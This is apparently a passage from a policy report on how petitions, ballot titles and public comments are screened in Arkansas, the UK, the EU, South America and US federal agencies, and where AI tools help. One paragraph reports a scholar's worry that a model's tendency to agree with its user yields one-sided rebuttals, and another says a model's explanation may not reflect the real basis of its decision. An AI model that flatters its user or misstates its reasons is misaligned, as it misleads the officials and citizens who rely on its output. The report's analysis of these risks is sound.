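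Padding lowers the score even more. "This measure amends the Arkansas Constitution" scores 12.3 on its own. If the drafter adds "That is what it does", which tells the voter nothing new, the two sentences together score 5.9. The formula averages over the whole title, so a few long words raise the score only a little if there are enough short ones around them. Standerfer's examples and some of Brooks's therefore make the test look harder to pass than it is. He found it difficult to imagine a compliant title for a measure on medical marijuana, since the phrase has seven syllables in two words.

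If the aim is a title that voters can understand, the formula makes both kinds of error. It would falsely reject "This measure amends the Arkansas Constitution" and falsely admit a shuffled or padded title. A language model would probably catch a title that makes no sense or reverses the measure's meaning, because it can compare the title with the measure. Its assessment of clarity would be much harder to check, though. Anyone can recompute a Flesch-Kincaid score and find a rounding error, but there is no equivalent calculation for a model's assessment that a title is confusing.

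### Simple words and full descriptions

Arkansas courts require a ballot title to give voters a fair understanding of a measure and to include anything that would give them serious ground for reflection. The title must also be brief, partly because voters have at most ten minutes to mark a ballot. These requirements already conflicted, and the reading-level limit makes it harder to meet them all.

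In his letter of 2 June, Griffin rejected Standerfer's title for its reading level but listed things it should have included, such as the sections of the constitution that the measure would amend. He also wanted "legal voter" changed to "qualified electors". Meanwhile, Standerfer was trying to remove long words. She felt she couldn't drop "fundamental", which has four syllables, because the measure would have created fundamental rights. When Griffin certified the title, he warned the group that it might still lose a challenge in court because the measure was so complex. The Arkansas Supreme Court doesn't defer to him on titles, so a sponsor can satisfy the formula, spend a year collecting signatures, and then lose because the simplified title left something out.

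The formula may be hardest for referendum sponsors to satisfy, because they can't simplify the law they want to repeal. A canvasser in the lawsuit described an earlier referendum on an education law of more than 100 pages, for which the approved title was over 8,000 words long. Brooks expected very long titles to become normal under the Act, because using shorter words would take more of them to say the same thing.

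By April 2026, the two requirements had become very hard for one sponsor to meet together. Griffin rejected the proposed Natural Environment Amendment for the fourth time, and Ezel's *AR Opinion No. 2026-034* (2026) gives several reasons, including that the title left out important parts of the measure. Griffin could have supplied a fuller title himself, but he judged that a title detailed enough to be accurate would have scored above the eighth-grade limit.

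## How are petitions screened, and what have parliaments handed to AI?

The UK Parliament's staff can reject a petition on any of 22 published grounds. None can be applied by calculation alone, as Arkansas's reading-level limit can, but some are still easy to apply. A request for a zebra crossing outside one school, for example, is a local matter, and a model could label it correctly in seconds. But most rejections depend on whether two petitions ask for the same thing or whether a request is clear enough, and staff decisions on those questions can be hard to predict.

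### From five supporters to a debate

The first filter, the five-supporter minimum, involves no judgement, and most petitions probably never get past it. *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019*, an academic study of the site's data, found that about 65% of the petition numbers generated between 2015 and 2019 never led to a published petition, whether open or rejected. The committee attributed this mainly to a lack of supporters, though technical errors and offensive or defamatory text also accounted for some cases.

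Staff then check the rest against the standards. In evidence to a House of Commons inquiry, the Petitions Committee (2026) reported that its team had checked 18,269 petitions in the current Parliament by 25 March 2026. It had rejected 13,739 and opened 4,530, and about 1,000 more were waiting. Since 2015, staff have rejected 114,694 petitions (78%) and opened 31,563.

Much of the work behind these totals is editing. Staff redrafted about 90% of the petitions that opened, and the creators approved the new wording. A model that could only accept or reject each petition as submitted would have rejected many of these or published them with their faults.

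*Written evidence submitted by Professor Christopher J. Carman* asks the committee to state whether it is a gatekeeper, an advocate for petitioners or a neutral arbiter between them and the government. Staff who help someone rewrite a petition are acting partly as advocates. Carman's earlier survey of people who had petitioned the Scottish Parliament suggests that this matters. Petitioners who thought the process was fair had much more trust in the political system, while getting what they asked for made no statistically significant difference. People who already trust the system may be more likely to call the process fair, so the survey doesn't prove that better treatment creates trust. It is still a reason not to judge a screener only by how fast it processes petitions.

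The queue does cause problems. One request for a pedestrian crossing gained its five supporters within six minutes in June 2025, and UK Parliament records that staff rejected it 24 days later. Staff took 99 days to reject another petition, which was about the number of petitions they turn down. Delay can do more harm to a valid petition, because public attention moves on. A petition for offshore detention of illegal migrants waited a month to open, then passed 100,000 signatures in three days.

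Of the 3,758 petitions that opened in 2025, half got fewer than 100 signatures, 200 reached the 10,000 needed for a government response, and 43 reached 100,000. Even 43 is a lot for the committee. In April 2026 it had 14 petitions waiting for a debate and about 13 Mondays before mid-October on which to hold one, and it warned that it might have to refuse more debates. A model that helped staff open petitions faster would lengthen the queue for debates unless MPs found more time.

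### The reasons staff give

Staff give each rejection a code and usually an explanation. The table compares the 65,762 rejections in the 2011–2019 study with the 100 most recent published rejections as of 25 March 2026. The recent rejections are from Repetition.me (2026), an independent site that copies the official data.

| Code | Meaning | 2011–2019 | 20–25 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A similar petition is already open | 52.3% | 58% |
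| No-action | No clear request to government or Parliament | 17.7% | 17% |
| Irrelevant | Not their responsibility | 25% | 13% |
| Local | Calls for action at a local level | No separate code | 7% |
| Already-happening | The government already does it | No separate code | 5% |
| Honours | Asks for an honour or appointment, or its removal | 3.9% | 0% |
| Fake name, or freedom of information request | Unsuitable name, or a request for records | 0.7% | 0% |

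The 2026 column covers less than a week, when potholes and student loans were popular subjects, so it is only a rough guide to the year. The mix can change sharply with the news. Staff rejected 2,330 of the 2,540 petitions dated 25 June 2016, two days after the Brexit referendum, mostly as duplicates. Neither column includes petitions whose text Parliament withholds.

The "already-happening" code has no counterpart in the published standards. Staff used it for a petition to keep funding the BBC World Service, presumably because they don't count a request to carry on as before as a request for action. That reading is sensible, but a model given only the published list might well admit the petition. The government also won't necessarily keep doing something because it does it now, and the petitioner may be worried that it will stop.

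At the other extreme, the UK Parliament's standards allow staff to reject anything that "wouldn't be appropriate to publish as a parliamentary petition". Parliament doesn't publish the text of petitions rejected on this ground, so outsiders can't see how staff interpret the vaguest rule on the list. The rest of the archive is unusually open. UK Parliament's *All petitions* lists 52,033 petitions from the 2019–2024 Parliament, including rejected ones, and anyone can download them, for example to test a model.

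### Which grounds need judgement?

UK Parliament staff rejected the petition *Install a Zebra crossing on a dangerous road close to a primary school* because it concerned a local issue, and suggested that its creator contact an MP or local councillor. Petitions like this are among the easiest to screen, and staff could safely let a model identify them and draft the replies.

Other local cases are less obvious. In the March list, staff gave the same code to a petition asking the central government to fix Hampshire County Council's failures in road management, and to one asking for a branch to Aylesbury from East West Rail, a line the national government is backing. Staff probably rejected them because both concern particular places. A model that checked only which body was responsible could accept them.

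"No clear action" is much harder to predict. One UK Parliament petition asked in its title for a Commons debate on whether the country should have a statutory AI law. That seems to be a clear request, and the House of Commons can hold a debate. Staff replied that they couldn't tell what action the petitioner wanted "in regards to a law on AI". They apparently wanted a position on the law itself, since any successful petition can lead to a debate. The published standards don't distinguish between asking for a debate and taking a position.

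Another odd case is the UK Parliament petition *Criminalise Anti-AI Slurs*, which asked the government to classify the word "clanker", an insult for robots and AI systems, as hate speech. Staff rejected it, saying it wasn't clear what the petitioner wanted and explaining that there is no official list of words that count as a hate crime. The request is fairly specific, even if it rests on a misunderstanding of the law. A careful screener could have accepted it, asked the petitioner to propose a change in the law, or rejected it.

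Petitioners also have very little space to explain their request. One used a petition to complain that the site's character limits made it hard to describe what the government should do, and said that staff had rejected most of their earlier petitions as unclear or outside the government's control. UK Parliament rejected this petition as unclear too. A model might be more useful here as a drafting assistant, prompting petitioners for missing detail before they submit.

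Some petitions break several rules at once, and the rejection code may depend on which one staff notice first. In March, staff rejected a request for more police on "our street" as a duplicate, although it also concerned a local issue. They did the same with a call for a vote of no confidence in the government, which the standards prohibit outright. In the 2011–2019 study, some petitions about local roads were under "no-action", where they probably didn't belong. A model that chose a different code might be right, and the petitioner would then get different advice, such as to contact a councillor instead of signing another petition.

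Duplicates and unclear requests made up 75 of the 100 rejections in the March list, so the near-mechanical grounds, where automation would be safest, cover only a small part of the workload.

### When are two petitions the same?

Software can look for duplicate petitions by counting shared words. One simple measure divides the number of words two titles share by the total number of distinct words in the two titles. The table applies it to two pairs that staff judged to be duplicates and to one invented petition.

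| New petition | Open petition | Overlap | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI in the UK | Ban all use of AI in the UK | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 | Yes |
| Get rid of the petitions site | Shut down the UK Government and Parliament Petitions system | 2 ÷ 13 = 0.15 | Yes |
| Do not ban AI in the UK (invented) | Ban all use of AI in the UK | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 | No, the opposite |

Checking for shared words is a good way to find duplicates of some UK Parliament petitions, such as *Ban AI in the UK*, but not of *Get rid of the petitions site*, which shares only "the" and "petitions" with its match. A cut-off low enough to catch that pair would also reject the invented petition as a duplicate of the one it opposes.

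Newer software instead compares meanings, by converting each petition into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The usual measure of how close two lists are is cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom half, which multiplies the lists' geometric lengths, means that only their direction counts. With lists of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. This method should give a high score to "get rid of the site" and "shut down the system", which mean much the same. It can also give a high score to a petition and its opposite, because both are about the same topic, so a person or a language model needs to compare the actual requests.

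Somebody also has to choose the similarity score above which a petition counts as a duplicate. Suppose a petition to bring water companies into public ownership is open, and two more arrive. One, for a referendum on public ownership, scores 0.88 against the first. The other, for a cap on the companies' dividends, scores 0.80. With a cut-off of 0.90, all three petitions can collect signatures. At 0.85 the referendum petition is rejected, and at 0.75 both new petitions are. Anyone who is angry about water companies can then sign only the petition for public ownership.

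Staff face the same choice without the numbers. On 24 March 2026 they rejected both "Bring water companies into public ownership" and "Hold a referendum to bring the water industry into public ownership" as duplicates. If they matched both to the same open petition, they treated the call for a referendum as a minor difference, even though some people would sign it because they wanted to vote against public ownership.

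The committee has a good reason for merging similar petitions, since a single petition avoids splitting support. If two similar petitions would each get 60,000 signatures, neither would reach the 100,000 needed for a possible debate. A merged petition would get 120,000, provided everyone accepted its wording. If half of the second petition's supporters refused to sign, the total would be only 90,000, which is too few for a debate, and the second group would have lost its own petition.

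The first petition opened on a request normally blocks later duplicates, even better-written ones, but only while it stays open, usually for six months. "Call a General Election" closed on 20 May 2025 with over three million signatures. Someone else had submitted "Call an immediate general election" eight days earlier, and according to UK Parliament records it opened on 5 June and gained more than a million signatures. A near-identical petition submitted in March might have been treated as a duplicate. The rule also gives campaigners a reason to file early, before they have worked out what they want.

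Since 2015, almost every duplicate rejection has included the number or address of the petition it supposedly repeats, so the petitioner can at least check the match. In the previous four years, 6.7% did. A UK Parliament petition from that earlier period, *Make petition rejection more reliable & informative*, called for this change and received three signatures. An AI screener should easily be able to continue the practice, because it has to find a matching petition before it can call anything a duplicate.

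### A legal decision in the European Union

The European Citizens' Initiative lets a million EU citizens ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. Organisers must register their initiative with the Commission before collecting signatures, as in Colorado. The Commission's decision on registration is much more formal than a UK petition check.

A registration request needs seven organisers living in seven different member states. Under Regulation 2019/788, the Commission normally has two months to decide. It must refuse an initiative that is manifestly abusive, frivolous or contrary to the EU's values, or that falls manifestly outside the Commission's power to propose laws. Because these grounds must be manifest, the Commission has to register doubtful cases. If it thinks an initiative falls outside its powers, it must first send the organisers its objections and let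 them amend the text. It can also register only the part within its powers. If it still refuses, it must give reasons and tell the organisers how to challenge the refusal, including in the EU's General Court.

The regulation does not prohibit duplicates, so two groups with similar aims can each collect signatures for their own wording, though this may split their support.

Court review has changed results, though slowly. In 2013 the Commission refused to register Minority SafePack, a set of 11 proposals to protect national and linguistic minorities, saying some fell outside its powers but not identifying which. The General Court annulled the refusal in February 2017 because the organisers could not tell what was wrong or how to fix it. The Commission then registered nine of the proposals. The initiative collected more than a million signatures, but in 2021 the Commission declined to propose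 new laws in response.

Even a good legal remedy can come too late for a campaign about current events. Stop TTIP, an initiative against trade agreements with the United States and Canada, also won in court in 2017, nearly three years after the Commission refused it. By then the organisers had collected over three million signatures unofficially, and the talks with the United States had stalled.

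The UK couldn't copy this procedure for every petition, because its staff check more petitions in a typical fortnight than the Commission has ruled on since the scheme began in 2012. But the Minority SafePack judgment suggests that any screener should at least explain what is missing from a petition it rejects. "No clear action" is little help to a petitioner without that explanation. A language model could write such explanations cheaply, but even a fluent one may not give the real basis for the model's decision, so staff would have to check that it fits the petition and the rule.

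### Searching and labelling in Brazil

The Petitions Committee's account of its work describes staff doing the checks and doesn't mention AI. Parliaments elsewhere have begun using AI for related tasks, mostly where a mistake doesn't exclude anyone. *Democratic innovation through AI in parliaments* (De Vrieze, 2025) reports that Italy's Chamber of Deputies uses AI to find similar amendments, and that Brazil's uses it to group amendments and categorise citizens' comments on bills. Finding similar amendments is much like checking petitions for duplicates, except that members of parliament usually have staff who can object to a bad match.

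In a more unusual use of AI, Brazil's Senate searches citizens' past proposals for ideas that could go into new bills. Citizens can post ideas for laws on its e-Cidadania website, and an idea that gets 20,000 supporters in four months goes to a Senate committee. Most fall far short, and until recently those went no further. *Cidadãos ajudam a escrever projetos de lei com ferramenta de inteligência artificial* ("Citizens help write bills with an artificial intelligence tool"; Civic Tech Field Guide, 2026) describes a new search tool that gives them another chance. When a senator asks the Senate's advisers for help with a bill, the tool searches the archive for ideas on the same theme. The advisers choose which ones to use, and can credit them in the bill's written justification.

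This reverses the usual effect of screening, because an idea with 12 supporters can reach someone who is drafting a law. The worst direct result of a poor match is a few wasted minutes for an adviser. A missed idea is no worse off than before, unless senators assume that the tool has found everything relevant. The tool works only on subjects that a senator has already chosen, so it gives citizens more influence over the content of bills than over what the Senate takes up.

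The Senate also uses AI to show people whether a public hearing answered their questions. Officials read out some of the questions citizens send in, but speakers sometimes cover others without mentioning them. Staff prompt a model to compare each question with the transcript, review the results, and mark the relevant moment in the video. Staff searched more than 1,800 events held between 2013 and 2024, according to *Spotlight on public engagement practice* (2025), published by IPEN, a network of people who work on parliamentary engagement. Among more than 23,000 contributions, they found over 2,700 questions that had been answered indirectly, or about 12%.

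That figure measures output rather than accuracy. Reviewers can easily catch a false match by watching the video, but to find a missed answer they would have to search the whole hearing. A question may also be labeled as answered when a speaker only touched on its subject. This does little harm when the label only leads someone to a video, but it would do more if the Senate began treating such questions as closed.

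### Chile's admissibility assistant

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has designed a tool that comes closer to deciding what may proceed. *Admissibility assistant* (2024), published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a global organisation of parliaments, describes a model that advises whether a bill is admissible. Chile's constitution lets only the president propose bills on some subjects, including many spending measures. If a deputy proposes such a bill, the chamber's presiding officer should declare it inadmissible, but members can overturn that ruling.

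In this design, software converts laws and chamber rules into the same kind of number lists that duplicate searches use. The system searches them for provisions that seem relevant to the bill, and a language model uses those provisions to write an admissibility study with arguments. Officials can check the provisions the model relied on, though it could still miss or misread one.

The Chamber expects people to validate the output "at all times". The risks it lists include staff delegating the whole task to the model and blaming the tool for what it produces. Both risks are real, because a well-argued study is harder to disagree with than a simple label. An official who reads the model's case against a bill before forming an opinion may never think of the case for it. Asking the model to argue both sides would help.

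The table compares the three South American tools.

| Tool | What it produces | Who decides | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, idea search | Citizens' ideas related to a bill | Senate advisers and the senator | A first example, no accuracy figures |
| Brazil, question tagging | Possible answers in hearing transcripts | Staff who review each result | Totals, no error rates |
| Chile, admissibility assistant | A reasoned opinion on a bill | Officials and deputies | A design, no test results |

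The Chilean design uses accuracy as a measure of success only "when correctness can be determined". The same qualification applies to "no clear action" in the UK. The Chilean tool deals with bills from the president and deputies, who have the standing to dispute a bad opinion, but a first-time petitioner who received the same document might give up.

### Ranking can have the same effect as rejection

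Madrid's city council launched Decide Madrid, a website for citizens' proposals, in 2015. To reach a citywide vote, a proposal needed the support of 1% of residents aged 16 or over, about 27,000 people, within a year. Residents posted more than 20,000 proposals in the first few years, but only two got enough support, and the city put both to a vote in February 2017.

Many of the others were surely unpopular or outside the city's powers. But nobody could read 20,000 proposals, so their order on the site also mattered. Suppose that 5,000 new visitors come each day and read only the first 20 proposals. If 30% of them would support a particular proposal, it gains 1,500 supporters a day in the top 20 and reaches 27,000 in 18 days, but gains none in 21st place. Ranking proposals by support then widens the gap every day.

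The UK government's petitions site added a list of trending petitions to its home page, which didn't need AI and couldn't reject any petitions. Scott Hale and colleagues reported in 2018 that the total number of signatures per day didn't rise after the change, but more of them went to petitions that were already popular, at the expense of the rest.

A recommendation system goes further by giving each visitor a different list. In 2017 Iván Cantador and colleagues tested several methods on past data from Decide Madrid, using residents' comments to indicate their interests. Such a system could help someone who cares about cycling find a good proposal on page 400. It could also make new proposals harder to find, because many methods rely on how earlier users responded to a proposal. Testing on past behaviour also favours methods that predict what people would have found anyway under the old ranking.

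The operator of a site like this has to decide what the ranking is for. Sorting by support helps popular proposals reach the threshold, while sorting by date favours whoever posted last. A city could reserve some of the top places for proposals chosen at random from those that few people have seen, to give each at least a small audience. It could also publish how many times the site has displayed each proposal. Residents could then see whether a proposal with 60 supporters had been displayed 200 times or 20,000, and could tell an unpopular idea from one that hardly anyone had seen.

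## What do US agencies let AI do with public comments, and is it lawful?

Several US federal agencies use AI to sort or label public comments, and the law doesn't forbid it. But an agency must consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones. The main legal risk is that an agency fails to answer a significant one because a model mislabeled it.

### The duty to consider comments

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the 1946 law that governs federal rulemaking. Agencies must let people submit "written data, views, or arguments" and may adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented" (quoted in Student Defense's *Complaint*, 2025). A court can set aside a rule that is arbitrary or capricious. In its 1983 *State Farm* decision, the Supreme Court said that a rule is arbitrary or capricious if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect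 of the problem.

Courts have interpreted these provisions to require agencies to respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a relevant point that, if correct, would require changing the rule. The agency can disagree, but it has to explain why. It doesn't have to reply to each person separately. The EPA advises commenters that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters.

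Labelling a comment "not substantive" is a screening decision, because staff who trust the label will think they have no duty to answer the comment. The labels "duplicate" and "general support" can have the same effect.

The officials who sign a rule don't have to read every comment themselves. But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that it is far from clear where the limit lies. By the court's reasoning, a fair summary should be acceptable even if a model wrote it.

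### What agencies have disclosed

*AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026), by the consultancy Cadmus, describes how contractors process EPA comments without AI. They download each submission and convert it to a common format. One reviewer divides it into coded snippets, a second checks the coding, and the two discuss any disagreement. The contractors then group the comments by topic for the EPA, which writes the responses.

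AI tools now do parts of this work, or soon could. The table's entries for the first two tools come from a Bloomberg article excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the EPA entries from National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), and the last entry from HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*.

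| Agency | What the tool does | Stage | Classed as high-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Labels each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral | In use | SEJ does not say |
| Department of Transportation | Sorts comments and detects their sentiment | In use, according to its AI plans | SEJ does not say |
| EPA | Finds "substantive material" in comments | Not yet deployed | No |
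| EPA Region 8 (a regional office) | Summarises comments and drafts responses | Pilot | No |
| Administration for Children and Families | Tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent, and drafted summaries | Retired | No, under an earlier classification |

Some agencies also use software to remove duplicates. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) describes a tool that reduced 300,000 comments on one proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones.

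The CDC's stance labels help only a little with the legal duty, because a comment's significance doesn't depend on which side its author takes. If a nurse supports a staffing rule but points out that its formula ignores night shifts, her comment would probably be labeled "supports". Staff may miss her objection if they read the opposing comments more closely because they expect to find objections there. Sentiment detection has a similar weakness, since a furious comment and a polite one can make the same technical point.

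The EPA's planned tool comes much closer to applying the legal test. If it works well, it could find a good point on page 60 of an attachment that a tired contractor would miss. But staff would have less reason to look at what it left out, so its mistakes would be harder to notice.

Agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy an AI tool labeled high-impact. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OMB, the White House budget office, applies this label when AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision that has legal or other substantial consequences for people's health, safety or rights. The EPA says the Region 8 pilot doesn't qualify because its output is not the "principal basis" for decisions.

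The EPA's reading is reasonable if the decision is the final rule, which rests on much more than a summary of comments. It is less convincing if the decision is whether to answer a particular objection, because the model's label could easily be the only basis for that. OMB's definition doesn't specify which decision counts. Under the EPA's reading, an agency could probably use a model for most of its comment sorting without ever having to assess the risks.

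The EPA's public statements also don't quite match. The EPA says in its guidance for commenters, last updated in October 2025, that humans draft responses to comments, but its inventory of AI uses lists a pilot in which a model drafts responses. The EPA may mean that a person revises every draft, but commenters would still want to know whether someone who had read their comment wrote the first version of the reply.

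### The endangerment repeal

Between January and early October 2025, the EPA added a section on AI to its commenting page. The agency says there that it may use AI for "certain rulemakings", which it does not name. The listed uses include identifying substantive comments, separating the arguments in them, sorting the arguments by theme and writing summaries. The EPA promises human supervision throughout.

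At the time, the EPA was working to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases endanger public health and supported federal limits on vehicle emissions. JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that the proposal drew more than 570,000 comments and that the EPA announced the final repeal on 12 February 2026, a little over six months after publishing the proposal. At 15 minutes per comment, reading them all in six months would take more than 140 full-time staff. Grouping form letters would sharply reduce the reading, and the comment total could be inflated.

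The agency had a good reason to use AI and had said it might, but that doesn't show that it did. According to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, the agency first released its 2025 list two days before announcing the repeal. The list still describes the tool for finding substantive material as not yet deployed, which is weak evidence that EPA didn't use it on this docket.

Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reports that environmental groups demanded in their comments on the repeal a "detailed disclosure" of any use of AI. They argued that withholding this information would violate procedural requirements and remove a safeguard against error.

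### Is a model different from a contractor?

Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, says agencies have long delegated the sorting of public comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, he recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them into categories. He says software now does this quickly and "rather effectively". Courts did not require agency heads to do the earlier work themselves.

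Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect the APA to constrain agencies' use of AI very little. They think a court will ask whether evidence supports the final rule and whether the agency answered the significant comments and explained the rule coherently. If so, the court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI, unless something outside the rule suggests that staff relied on it too heavily. If the agency leaves a major objection unanswered, the rule will fail whether a model or a person missed it. But they warn that a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons may distrust them more on learning that AI helped write them.

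In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida objects that an agency could meet every written requirement without anyone there thinking about the comments. She imagines the housing department using AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the responses, with a person reviewing each draft before publication. The public might get longer and more individual replies than usual, although no official had read even the best comments in full. The APA requires written responses partly because writing one used to force somebody to engage with the objection, and using a model removes that effort.

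Aida also worries that an agency could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given the same order may develop doubts while drafting the reply and raise them. Aida thinks a model will not, and that its tendency to agree with the user could produce closed-minded drafts even from neutral instructions. That is too strong as a general claim, since an agency could also ask a model for the best objections to its own rule. But the agency chooses the instruction, and an agency in a hurry to finish a rule has little reason to ask for objections.

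Jones and Ünel might reply that practice already falls short of the ideal Aida defends. In their account, agencies largely settle a rule before they ask for comments, while industry and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. Aida doubts that agencies are so inflexible. Courts have had to develop a test for when a final rule differs too much from the proposal, which suggests that some rules do change after comments.

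The comparison with contractors is convincing for sorting comments if staff then read the comments behind each category, but it is much weaker for drafting replies. An official who edits a fluent draft rebuttal may never open the comment it rebuts, and replying is the step where the APA most clearly calls for the agency's own thinking. Coglianese himself told Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, that the case for transparency and public input grows as AI gets closer to making or informing major policy decisions.

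### Does an agency have to explain its model?

When an agency uses a mathematical model to support a rule, courts require it to explain the model's assumptions and methods and to defend them if challenged. Ascher and Lewis argue that the same should apply to a language model. The agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable.

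The older cases fit well when a language model estimates a rule's costs or proposes a pollution limit. They fit less well when it only sorts comments, because the labels aren't evidence for the rule. A court could plausibly treat the sorting as office work, like a contractor putting comments into folders, or decide that the model deserves more scrutiny than a contractor because it determines which objections reach officials.

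If courts did require an explanation, some agencies would struggle to give one. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, tested AI on comments about environmental reviews and found simple chat-based use inconsistent and hard to explain. They tried smaller steps instead, such as extracting each concern with a supporting quotation that staff can check. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the rules for buying most commercial AI are also poorly suited to getting information about how a model was trained.

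The "black box" problem is easy to overstate, at least when AI is used to sort comments. A judge can read a comment and decide whether a model was right to label it "general support", even without seeing why the model chose that label. Contractors don't normally record their reasons for sorting an excerpt as they did, either.

Ascher and Lewis focus on a more extreme case in which staff approve whatever the model produces. Their example is a 2025 proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, to automate much of the work of repealing regulations. It allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds to review each comment. At that rate, an official would review all 570,000 comments on the endangerment repeal in 95 minutes. This would very probably be unlawful, but Ascher and Lewis accept that the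 scenario may be unrealistic and that the human supervision the EPA promises would change their analysis. They do not say how much supervision would be enough.

### An objection filed with the form letters

Suppose a health agency proposes a formula for the minimum number of nurses in hospitals, and 40,000 people send a union's letter in support. The nurse from the earlier example sends the letter too, but adds two sentences saying that the formula counts only daytime patients, so a hospital could comply and still leave one nurse with 30 patients at night. Software finds that 95% of her text matches the letter and groups her comment with the other copies. A model labels the group "general support for higher staffing". In the final rule, the agency thanks these commenters in a paragraph and leaves the formula unchanged.

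A hospital workers' union sues, and must first show that the rule harms its members. It must then show that the nurse made her point clearly and on time, that the point was significant, that the agency didn't answer it anywhere in the final rule, and that the omission mattered. If a hospital association raised the same problem and got a reasoned reply, the claim fails, as it should. The agency's lawyers might also argue that two sentences at the end of a form letter were too brief to require an answer.

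The agency's failure is visible in the published rule, so the union doesn't have to prove anything about AI. It makes no legal difference whether a model, a contractor or an official misfiled the comment.

The hard part is finding the comment. The nurse knows what she wrote but may never read several hundred pages of agency responses. The union's lawyers can search the docket, but if the agency follows the EPA's practice for mass campaigns, it will post only one sample letter and the total number of near-duplicates. The nurse's version should still be in the agency's files and in the record that goes to court, though nobody may think to look for it. In the 2024 example, the software merged about 270,000 comments into others. If just one in a thousand of those comments made a new point that the software missed, about 270 points would have been lost.

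The union has a much harder case if a model identifies the nurse's point and drafts an empty reply. Suppose the final rule says, "The agency considered staffing at all hours and finds the formula adequate." The union can argue that this explains too little, and a court may agree. But to prove that nobody at the agency considered the comment, the union would need the model's instructions, its output and some evidence of what staff read.

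The court record may contain none of that. Agencies generally leave internal deliberations out of it, and courts usually presume the record is complete unless a challenger gives good reason to doubt it. The EPA has already withheld its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools as deliberative, and would probably say the same about draft replies. An agency therefore takes a bigger legal risk by using a model that misses a comment than by using one that writes bland replies to every comment.

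Agencies don't yet have a settled way to show that they considered a comment. At a workshop described in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary*, participants wondered how an agency should respond if someone claims that an AI system did not adequately consider their comment. They repeatedly discussed how hard it is to define consideration and prove that it happened. AI could make part of this easier if, before publishing a rule, an agency had a second model search the original comments, including the form letters, for points that the draft responses don't answer. A union could run the same check after the rule is published, but only on the comments the agency had posted.

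### Asking agencies what they did

Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests using the comment process to find out how agencies use AI. In a comment on a proposed rule about federal employees, his organisation, Governing for Impact, asked whether the personnel office had used AI, which product it had used, how it had acquired the product and what data the product was trained on. Governing for Impact also asked for the prompts and outputs, what staff did with the outputs and how they checked them, and whether outside contractors were involved.

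Agencies must disclose the critical factual material behind a proposed rule, which is the legal basis for asking them to disclose their use of AI. Ascher concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI. But he argues that if a comment makes a legal case for disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply, even if it refuses. Denying that it used AI would also be awkward for the agency if contrary evidence emerged later.

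The method's weakness is its timing, because an agency sorts most comments after the comment period closes. A commenter can therefore ask only what the agency intends to do, and the answer normally arrives with the final rule, too late to comment on the tool. Jones and Ünel suggest that agencies invite comments on the choice of model and its risks. This would work better if agencies did it in the original proposal.

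Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have so far produced little. The advocacy group Student Defense asked the Education Department in July 2025 for records on AI in rulemaking, including contracts, staff guidance and risk assessments, and sued in October after getting no decision. It sued again in June 2026 over newer requests, two of which concerned rulemaking (Student Defense 2026). The suits show that the department was slow to answer, but they don't show that it used AI on comments.

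PEER, which represents environmental employees, and another group asked the EPA in March 2026 for records about AI and chemical assessments. The agency identified only its public inventory and impact assessments that it withheld. It said it had no records in 13 other categories. The groups appealed in September.

Without the inventories, the public would know much less about the CDC's or the EPA's tools. But they describe types of use, and a commenter also needs to know whether the agency used a tool on a particular rule. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, proposes that agencies disclose when, how and which AI they use in rulemaking, with a clear notice on any document that AI helped to produce. She writes for Public Citizen, a consumer group that would prefer agencies not to use AI in rulemaking at all. Such a notice would take an agency very little work and would be useful even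 to people who think AI sorts comments well.

### Guidance and rulings up to late 2026

Formal guidance leaves most of these questions open. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States says that algorithmic tools may make agencies' decisions cheaper and more consistent, but that they raise concerns about displacing human judgement. Its recommendations are advisory. OMB's rules bind agencies, but their strictest requirements are for high-impact uses, and the EPA says its comment tools are not high-impact. H.R. 67, a bill in Congress, would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments.

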